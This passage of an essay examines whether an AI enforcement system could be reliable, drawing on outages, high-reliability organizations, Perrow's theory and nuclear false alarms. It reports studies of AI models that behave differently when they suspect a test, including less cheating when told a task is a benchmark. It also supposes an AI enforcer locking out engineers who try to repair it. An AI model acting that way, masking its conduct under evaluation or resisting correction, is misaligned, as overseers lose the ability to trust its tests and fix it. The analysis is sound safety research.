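A run of outages in November 2026 made many people wonder whether they were connected. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures in Microsoft's email and office services on November 11, the US air traffic network on November 13, JPMorgan Chase on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on November 17. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and said AI was not involved. The cluster is therefore poor evidence for a worldwide cascade. Large organizations often have outages, and some will fall in the same week by chance.

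The NSA's outage may still have an indirect connection to AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and organizations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, and that this was what happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources agreed. But *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was not known whether AI or a person had found the particular flaw.

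*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. After it was working again, managers staggered employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on it. Google and Cloudflare had the same problem when everyone returned at once. A source told Matishak that the agency's classified work continued throughout.

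Defenders have good reason to install security patches quickly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a report in which Google found attackers using AI to work out which flaws a patch corrects, then exploiting those flaws on machines that do not yet have it. Publishing a patch therefore shortens the time left to install it, and testing it for an extra week increases the risk of attack. An enforcement system would face the same choice between testing and speed whenever it sent its classifiers a description of a new weapon that a plotter might intercept.

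The air traffic failure has the clearest explanation so far, and it resembles a true cascade more than the three software failures do. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) covers testimony to Congress by Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Technicians had failed to install a router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. When they returned on November 13, the router still had trouble connecting because of a flaw in the fiber optic line, and a technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights had intermittent problems with radar and communications, on both main and backup lines.

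Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m., and flights resumed at 8:15. The network stabilized once L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked the Arkansas site and another in Texas. In the simple model, a flood like this can grow if *R*, the average number of new messages that each failed message prompts, is above 1. Blocking the sources brings *R* back below 1.

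The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber. The router's maker said earlier that the device had worked as the installer configured it. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blames L3Harris. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department has asked its inspector general to investigate. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* (2026) reports that Bedford was "surprised" that work in such a remote place had such a wide effect, and that more than 16,000 flights were canceled.

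### How people stopped these failures

People were able to end each of these failures because part of the world was still working. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) thanks customers and partners who worked around the clock to restore their systems. Those people had computers that did not run the faulty program, and physical access to the ones that did. Cloudflare's engineers still controlled the channel that had distributed the bad file and could use it to send a good one. Some customers may have bypassed Cloudflare. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask afterward, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether employees had moved their work to personal devices.

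The FAA could also put its system into a safe state, because keeping aircraft on the ground is very expensive but carries little danger. An enforcer has no equally safe state. In response to its outage, Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through unchecked if a check breaks. An enforcement system that failed open would let every plot through until somebody repaired it, while one that failed closed would block every laboratory it could not check, including those making vaccines. The best choice might depend on the threat, and the designers would have to make it before they knew what had broken.

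Crashes are also unusually easy to notice. Google's engineers started working on their crash within two minutes because error counts had jumped everywhere. Cloudflare's older software misclassified real people as bots without causing such errors. If a bad update made an enforcer's classifiers slightly too likely to flag one kind of research, every machine would appear to be running normally, and the first sign of the fault might be complaints from the laboratories the enforcer had closed.

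None of these systems could use force. People whom Cloudflare wrongly blocked saw an error page and could try again that afternoon. The CrowdStrike failure was more serious because it stopped computers that hospitals and airlines needed, but the software was not designed to stop people. An enforcer acting on the same kind of bad file might send drones to thousands of laboratories, and restoring an old copy of the file would not undo any injuries the drones had caused.

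An enforcer might also resist the repair. For part of the morning, Cloudflare's staff mistook an internal fault for an attack. An enforcement system could likewise mistake engineers for attackers when they tried to stop its updates and insert an old file. An AI Nanny built to resist interference, as Goertzel proposes, might lock them out while still pursuing the goals its makers gave it.

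## What high-reliability organizations do, and what they depend on

Perrow's theory implies that however carefully people run a complex, tightly coupled system, they can postpone a disaster but cannot rule one out. In 1984, the year *Normal Accidents* came out, the Berkeley researchers began to study organizations that seemed to do better. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine pilot, Roberts a psychologist and Rochlin a physicist. They studied air traffic control, Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

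Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case because they have few of the advantages of utilities and air traffic control. Those organizations select their staff carefully, train them for a long time and keep teams together, and controllers leave wide margins, such as five miles between aircraft. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe ships that launch and land jets on a short deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

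### How authority moves on a carrier

The researchers often saw the constant orders and salutes they expected from an aircraft carrier's steep formal hierarchy, but not during flight operations. Officers plan the next day's flights by arguing in person and by phone, and a superior decides only in the rare case that they can't agree. Events on the deck can move too fast for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing certain dangers. Superiors may review the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

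The crew also constantly check one another's work. A landing jet catches one of four cables stretched across the deck, each with its own engine to slow the jet. Before the landing, separate teams set the engines by hand to suit the aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and react if one sounds wrong. In 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise*, which involved about a million settings, no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. For the Navy as a whole, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences.

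An enforcer might need to do better than that. If 8,000 people a year attempted mass destruction, as in the earlier calculation, and the enforcer missed one attempt in a million, one would succeed about every 125 years. Roberts's own standard was lower. She counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. An enforcer that stopped 20,000 attempts in a row would meet this standard within two and a half years, but that record would be very little evidence of how it would perform over the following century.

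Dulac and colleagues object that Roberts's definition excludes almost no organization, because one with a worse record would soon have to close. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity, and they say the rate for carrier landings is relatively high. Still, the Navy has become safer. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these totals are not adjusted for how much it flew, and better aircraft may explain part of the decline.

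### Five habits

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research on such organizations into five habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes them, and the carriers illustrate each one.

1. Preoccupation with failure. People study every known failure and near miss, and take a long quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. The Navy's written flight guidelines are largely a record of past errors.
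2. Reluctance to simplify. The organization brings together people with different training, who challenge one another's explanations. On a carrier, young officers arrive with new ideas and long-serving petty officers defend the old methods, so somebody is always questioning even standard procedures.
3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing and asks whether its behavior has a known cause. In a carrier's combat center, several people have no task at a given moment except to watch the others.
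4. Commitment to resilience. Teams practice improvising. Most carrier officers know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.
5. Under-specification of structures. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm, like the sailor who halts landings.

Dietterich would like AI systems to adopt these habits, for example by watching their own behavior for anomalies and sending each problem to the person best able to solve it. He also thinks nobody should use AI for a dangerous task if the people around it cannot be highly reliable. His example is the South Wales police, who used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, with 2,451 false alarms. He thinks such a force could be reliable despite the false alarms, because officers at an event could check every match before acting. But an officer confronting somebody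 who may be armed could not check a match from a body camera.

An enforcement system would face both situations. In the earlier examples, its staff had 57 days to check a suspicious DNA order but only 17 minutes to check an attack on a power grid. Dietterich's rule would therefore permit AI to help with the orders but probably not to direct force in the fastest cases, where people would be of least use.

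### Central and local control

Perrow had already given a reason to doubt that an organization could be both disciplined and free to improvise. In his theory, tight coupling favors central control and complexity favors local control, which gives four combinations:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Either kind of control works (a post office) | Central control (a dam) |
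| Complex interactions | Local control (a university) | Needs both at once (a nuclear plant) |

In a nuclear plant, operators must follow instructions exactly because there is no time to argue, but must also depart from them when something happens that the instructions don't cover. Perrow concluded that no organization could fully satisfy both demands. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training when they cut back the emergency water, and this uncovered the core.

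In 1987 Weick proposed a way for an organization to keep central control while letting its members act alone. The organization first trains them to share the same premises, meaning assumptions about what matters and how to respond. The center thus exercises its control beforehand, through training and culture. A sailor on deck can act without asking the captain, because the captain would want the same thing.

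Dulac and colleagues find this less impressive than it sounds. The only decision sailors can make is to stop a landing, and the conditions for doing so are fairly simple. An enforcer has no similarly safe option, as the choice between failing open and failing closed showed. A local AI that could cancel an intervention on its own would prevent some wrongful enforcement but also let some plots through.

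People who share the same premises can also still lack information they need. Dulac and colleagues cite a study of the ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate groups had decided on the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, and none of them knew how their choices affected the others', so reasonable decisions could still combine to cause a fatal accident.

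### Copies of one AI as a crew

Copies of a single AI would seem to meet Weick's condition perfectly. The Navy spends months giving new sailors the same premises, then loses most of them within a few years, whereas a company can copy an AI model in minutes. If a copy in Lagos lost contact with the center, it would decide much as the center would have with the same information, to a degree no human organization can match.

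But the copies would also share mistakes, as the measurements of correlated errors suggest. They would be poor at the second of Weick's habits, which depends on people who see things differently. Dietterich recommends combining diverse AI models for the same reason. A carrier's crew share procedures and goals but have different jobs and experience. A designer could try to imitate the crew by giving different models the same rules, but models different enough to catch one another's mistakes would also be harder to coordinate when they couldn't communicate.

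Identical models don't necessarily work well together either. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how far to favor safety over cost.

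The teams' programs usually missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore could not have predicted how a team would behave from its model's capability or from the team's performance on the other task.

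Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often and were less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When an agent did notice, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task and less of it on the news task.

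Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. The researchers had agents review one another's work, and in some versions told the reviewers to look for safety problems. They also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. In 1991, La Porte and Paula Consolini reported a similar rule in high-reliability organizations, that anyone who sees a problem owns it until somebody who can solve it takes over. Although the rule may work for sailors, the similar instruction did not close the gap for copies of an AI on the sepsis task.

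The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. These teams therefore needed someone with authority over the whole program as well as shared premises. This is only modest evidence against the hope that copies would coordinate themselves, because the programmers in the basic teams could not talk to one another, and a group chat partly helped two of the more capable models on the sepsis task.

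The study's safety measure also counted failures to treat patients but not unnecessary treatment, so a program that treated every patient would have scored perfectly. Similarly, an enforcer that arrested everyone would never miss a plotter. A safety lead in an enforcement system would have to answer for both wrongful enforcement and lapses, and so would face the conflict between them that the other agents had avoided.

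### Whether the organizations were complex at all

The most serious objection to the Berkeley research is that the researchers may have studied the wrong organizations. Dulac and colleagues argue that these organizations were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, and that their good record therefore supports Perrow. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they affect one another, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The researchers visited carriers in peacetime, when a ship can delay flights or send a plane elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations".

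Dulac and colleagues draw a contrast with the space shuttle. Foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, or could do so without a backup, and NASA had issued more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. An AI enforcement system would be more like the shuttle, since engineers cannot fully explain why a modern AI model makes a particular decision.

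The objection is convincing for air traffic control but less so for the carriers. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that flight operations were so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task and the order in which it had to happen. Both descriptions may be right, since a crew can understand every machine aboard without anyone knowing how all the jobs fit together. Perrow's idea of complexity is mainly about how things fit together. But each job was familiar to somebody, and the crew rehearsed the combination repeatedly, so most of the harmful interactions had probably happened before.

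Some of the evidence that carriers become less reliable in combat is also weak. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding of the *Enterprise*, but Rochlin and colleagues say that it ran onto a rock off San Diego and that a difficult training exercise may have been partly to blame. The other case that Dulac and colleagues cite, the shooting down of an airliner, did happen during fighting, but it involved a cruiser, the *Vincennes*, rather than a carrier.

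La Porte had answered similar criticism in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He denied that his group had offered a general theory of how to prevent accidents, and said it had tried to describe how some unusual organizations performed so well. Two years later, he called such organizations "unlikely, demanding and at risk" in the title of another article. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, also concedes that the original studies covered only parts of larger organizations. For example, flight operations are a small part of what happens on a ship that houses and feeds six thousand people.

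The book adds that some habits of reliable organizations may be useless leftovers. It describes an officer who asked the purpose of one step in a gun drill. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War recognized that the man performing it was "holding the horses". Researchers who only watch a successful organization can easily mistake such a step for a cause of its success.

These replies answer the charge of claiming too much, but they weaken the research as an argument against Perrow. If high-reliability organizations are rare and hard to sustain, their existence does not show that a worldwide enforcer could become one. That would depend on whether it operated under the conditions that made them reliable.

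### Practice, and an AI that suspects a test

Dulac and colleagues point out that safety usually competes with another goal, such as launching on schedule, and that it was unusually easy for the organizations the Berkeley group studied to put safety first. An enforcer would also have this advantage over most organizations, because its whole purpose would be to prevent catastrophe and it would have no product to sell. It would still have to weigh lapses against wrongful enforcement.

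Practice is a harder condition to meet. A carrier's crew may set the landing engines 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day. An enforcer would get even more practice at routine work such as screening DNA orders, but attacks with a completely new weapon would be very rare. Engineers would have to run drills for them, which are informative only if the AI behaves as it would in a real attack.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one of the pre-release tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases whether it was in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The institute's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening.

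A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, and the evidence on behavior is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true aim changed its success rate a great deal, and telling it a false aim changed the rate a great deal in the opposite direction.

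The pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026) found a larger effect in a quick experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The statement hardly affected the previous version, which cheated more than half the time with or without it.

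Anthropic's audits found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave almost no indication of how the model's behavior had changed. Without that information, nobody would know whether a drill had made an enforcer appear safer or more dangerous than it was.

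Sailors usually know when they are in a drill too, and still learn from it, but the Navy can also judge them by how they land real aircraft every day. Frequent drills could also mislead an AI enforcer. If it went through nine realistic drills for every real attack, it would be right nine times in ten to assume that an apparent attack was a drill. Engineers could train it to act the same either way, as Anthropic's guidelines ask of Claude, but they would need drills that the AI could not recognize to check whether the training had worked.

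### Near misses, stable technology and money

The people listening on a carrier can hear a wrong setting before the plane lands. An enforcer would see far fewer of its near misses. If it overlooked somebody who released a virus and the virus failed to spread, it might never learn that it had made a mistake. Wrongful enforcement would be easier to detect, because a closed laboratory would complain. Engineers who learned mainly from complaints would keep making the classifier less suspicious, without seeing the plots they had begun to let through. (Even the carriers lost some of this information. Rochlin and colleagues note that nobody recorded a wrong setting if somebody corrected it in time.)

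Carriers also change slowly. In the 1980s their crews still recorded data from advanced radar with grease pencils, and the Navy usually adopted a new method only after a unit had shown that it worked better. Dulac and colleagues count few major changes in nearly 75 years, the greatest being the arrival of jets. But after each change, crews had to relearn at sea how to handle aircraft on the deck.

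An enforcement system would find it harder to keep its technology stable. Its opponents would invent new weapons, and its makers would want to replace its AI as better models appeared. Each replacement might be more capable but less familiar, like a new carrier whose crew has not yet learned to work together. Goertzel's AI Nanny would avoid much of this by blocking dangerous inventions and changing its own intelligence only slowly. Holding back everyone else's technology would give it the stable conditions that carriers have.

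Reliability also costs money. Carriers tolerate duplicated work and keep people in reserve, and their crews train for a long time before each deployment. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise. An AI enforcer's reserves would be cheaper in one respect, because adding copies of the AI takes only more computers. But the enforcer would also need inspectors, spare drones and reviewers with little to do on an ordinary day. Governments would probably pay for these after a city was destroyed, but twenty quiet years later they might see the expense as waste.

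### Why a quiet record can mislead

Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of known dangers at NASA the normalization of deviance. Engineers see something that violates their safety standards, nothing terrible happens, and they come to regard it as normal, which makes the next violation easier to accept. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. Before *Challenger*, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings on several flights that returned safely, and each return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable.

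In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are in a similar position. Competition rewards companies that release models quickly. A company that releases a model without a disaster takes this as evidence that its tests work. Researchers who find a problem may not reach the people who decide whether to release the model. The companies also largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

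They compare this last arrangement to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the official safety work. Software on that aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An outside watchdog would have helped only if it had its own experts. Barkett and colleagues observe that in AI, the necessary expertise accumulates among the people who build the systems. This would be even more true of an enforcer that had prevented others from building rivals.

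Barkett and colleagues base their argument on parallels with three disasters, the third being Three Mile Island, and not on measurements inside AI companies. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases do not show how often such drift ends in failure. Other organizations may work under the same pressures for decades without a disaster, and nobody investigates them as thoroughly.

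The part about past success matters most for an enforcer. Suppose its engineers slightly relax a classifier that has been raising too many false alarms, and no attack follows. They relax it again, with the same result. After twenty quiet years, they might believe that the system allows a catastrophe only once in a thousand years. But if the true rate were once in a hundred years, the chance of twenty quiet years would still be 82 percent, compared with 98 percent at the lower rate. The quiet record is only 1.2 times as likely with the safer system, so it is weak evidence of safety. An AI that adjusted its own rules would be learning from the same evidence, though it might do the arithmetic correctly.

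Barkett and colleagues recommend that each new AI system have its own evidence of safety, whatever the record of earlier systems, and that a safety unit outside the normal chain of command have the power to delay a release. They also recommend an anonymous system for reporting mistakes, like the one used in American aviation. An enforcement system would have trouble offering its own staff anonymous reporting, because it would be monitoring them too.

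## How well Perrow's theory fits the accident record

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers mostly studied different organizations, so their findings could not settle which theory was right. Scott Sagan compared the theories directly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. The US nuclear forces were complex and tightly coupled. If good organization could prevent system accidents in any such system, it should have done so in this one, which had strict discipline, constant training, many backups and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accidental war.

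In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan says the optimists do not assume that people are perfectly rational, only that a well-designed organization can make up for human weaknesses. He used formerly classified records to examine accidents and near misses, including several during the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than the optimists' did.

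### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the 1970s the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, linked its satellites and radars through computers in a Colorado mountain. The computers sent warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

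On November 9, 1979, screens at all three places showed a huge Soviet missile attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers noticed that the screens did not match the sensors. The satellites that detect missile launches were working normally but did not confirm any, and the radars detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

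The attack was a simulation. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but according to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. *Machine Failing* adds that a circuit in a ground station had briefly failed at the same time. If so, the alarm fits Perrow's description well, since a routine test and a minor fault combined in a way nobody had anticipated.

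Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" and had corrected the errors before they could cascade. He wrote that new limits on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The following March, the system matched a simulated target to a real one during a test at a radar site that was not yet operating (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *False Events*, 1980).

A different fault caused the next serious alarm, on June 3, 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. Some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages showed 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and the false warning happened again three days later. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though they could not get it to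 fail again in tests. This time Brown warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, and said people would catch it.

It is hard to tell how close these alarms came to disaster, because the accounts conflict. In the best-known story, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Kimball also writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in 1979, which Brown denied in his memo. A later Archive posting says that eight minutes after the missiles appeared on screen, NORAD concluded that an attack was underway, which is hard to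 reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Sagan could not have resolved all of this because, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out, he did not have the documents that were declassified after his book.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Tensions were already high because the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he judged this one to be false.

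Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. His briefings had taught him that a real American attack would be massive, and five missiles were too few. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that he also distrusted the satellite system. The ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual. Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, reports that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

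Petrov's first reason would have been useless to the Americans, because their screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, which is what he expected a real attack to look like. But both the American and Soviet officers had information that had not passed through the faulty part. People reviewing an enforcer's alarms would also need such information.

### Why both sides can claim the nuclear record

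Nuclear warning systems are the closest precedent for a worldwide enforcer. They watch large parts of the Earth, classify what they detect, and leave people a few minutes to decide whether to use enormous force. They can fail by missing a real attack or by prompting retaliation against an imaginary one. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. The systems can also react to each other. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

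Supporters of Perrow can cite the repeated false alarms, each with a cause that the previous repair did not address, while supporters of the high-reliability view can cite the fact that people caught every one. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes Sagan's evidence on these grounds, since readers can take it as proof of either good luck or good defenses.

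Sagan suspected that luck had helped keep the alarms from leading to war, since officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Officials also tended to blame a tape or a cheap chip rather than the design of the system, which made it harder to learn from the mistakes. The reply is that several more safeguards would have had to fail before a war began. The two sides disagree about whether those safeguards would have failed together in a crisis, and the record cannot settle this because they never failed together.

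The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also weak evidence, just as twenty quiet years would be weak evidence about an enforcer. American warning radars were already producing false alarms in 1960, when one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been 52 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would have been about 3 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence only against a very high risk.

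The record also covers only half of an enforcer's job, the handling of false alarms. No real nuclear attack occurred, so everyone who doubted an alarm was right, and nobody knows how often the same doubts would have led people to ignore a real attack. An enforcer would face real plots, so its staff could not safely assume by default that an alarm was false.

These cases also provide little evidence about automation, because people made the decision in all of them. The Soviet Union later developed a system called Perimeter that gave people a smaller role. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Soviet leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. No accidental launch is known, but much of the system's history remains secret.

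### A test on oil refineries

A handful of near misses cannot show whether complex, tightly coupled systems generally have more accidents than others. Researchers have to measure complexity and coupling in many similar systems and compare their accident records. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that very few such tests had been done since Perrow's book appeared, and set out to do one. Refineries suit this kind of test because they do similar work with different equipment and budgets.

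Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, reported on 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997. He measured reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances and compared it with each refinery's resources, a factor associated with coupling. The two were related, and chance alone would produce a relationship that strong in only about one sample in a hundred. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. A refinery with little money might, for example, keep fewer spare parts and have less freedom to shut down for repairs.

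In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow welcomed an earlier paper by Wolf and a colleague as support for his theory. But a hazardous release can come from one corroded pipe, which would not be a system accident, and a refinery with little money might have more corroded pipes because it had put off maintenance. A test of complexity also has to separate interactions from size, since a refinery with twice as many pipes has twice as many places to leak. Wolf's result is better evidence that slack helps than that certain accidents are unavoidable. It suggests that an enforcement system could become more tightly coupled over the years, without any change in its design, if governments cut its staff and spare equipment.

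### How few accidents qualify

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, is the theory's most persistent critic. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its terms are too vague to show which ones, and that it is of little use to policymakers. He also objects to attempts like Sagan's to add conflicts between interest groups to the theory, because he thinks this replaces Perrow's explanation with a different one.

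Perrow agrees that system accidents are rare. He reviewed four disasters that followed his book's first edition: the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, the explosion of *Challenger*, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He says none was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

This leaves the theory unusually dependent on Three Mile Island, and Hopkins disputes that example too. In his 2001 article, he attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in communicating information. The obvious evidence is the memo about Davis-Besse that reached other plants too late. Perrow answered that nobody could have picked out the crucial warning from thousands of reports.

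Investigators could test these explanations by checking how many plants with equally poor communication had no accident. Perrow complains that they rarely do this and instead blame the bad conditions they find at the scene. His own method has the same problem, since he started from accidents and looked for complexity and coupling in the systems that had them.

Even if Hopkins is right that better management could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and it could presumably prevent similar accidents in an enforcement system, somebody would still have to manage the system well for centuries. A preventable accident does as much damage as an unavoidable one, and it adds as much to the risk that remains after the time of perils. The narrowness of Perrow's theory is therefore not evidence that an enforcement system would be safe.

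The vagueness is a more serious problem. Perrow classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, which suggests they should have many accidents. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and that airliners are remarkably safe, whereas mining, which he considers much less complex, has always been dangerous. Perrow can reply that most mining disasters are component failure accidents, which he does not claim to predict. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because a high accident rate in a simple industry does not count against it.

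Perrow also admitted, in a footnote, that his classification might be circular. He may have judged some industries to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew roughly how often they had system accidents. Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying individual designs instead of whole industries, since two nuclear plants can differ greatly. An enforcement system has no accident record that could bias its classification or be used to check it.

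### Accidents caused by reasonable beliefs

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) defends Perrow against the charge that his theory covers too little. He says a theory of a few unavoidable accidents can be correct even if other theories explain the rest. But he thinks Perrow was wrong to assume that all the rest are avoidable.

His example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in 1988. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the metal skin into small panels, with straps around them to stop a tear from spreading, and the design could withstand cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. But on this aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one that ran past the straps.

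Boeing had tested the design by pressurizing half a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without causing any major cracks. But the test section was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha plane was 19 years old, had gaps between its metal sheets because of poor bonding, and had spent its life in warm, salty air.

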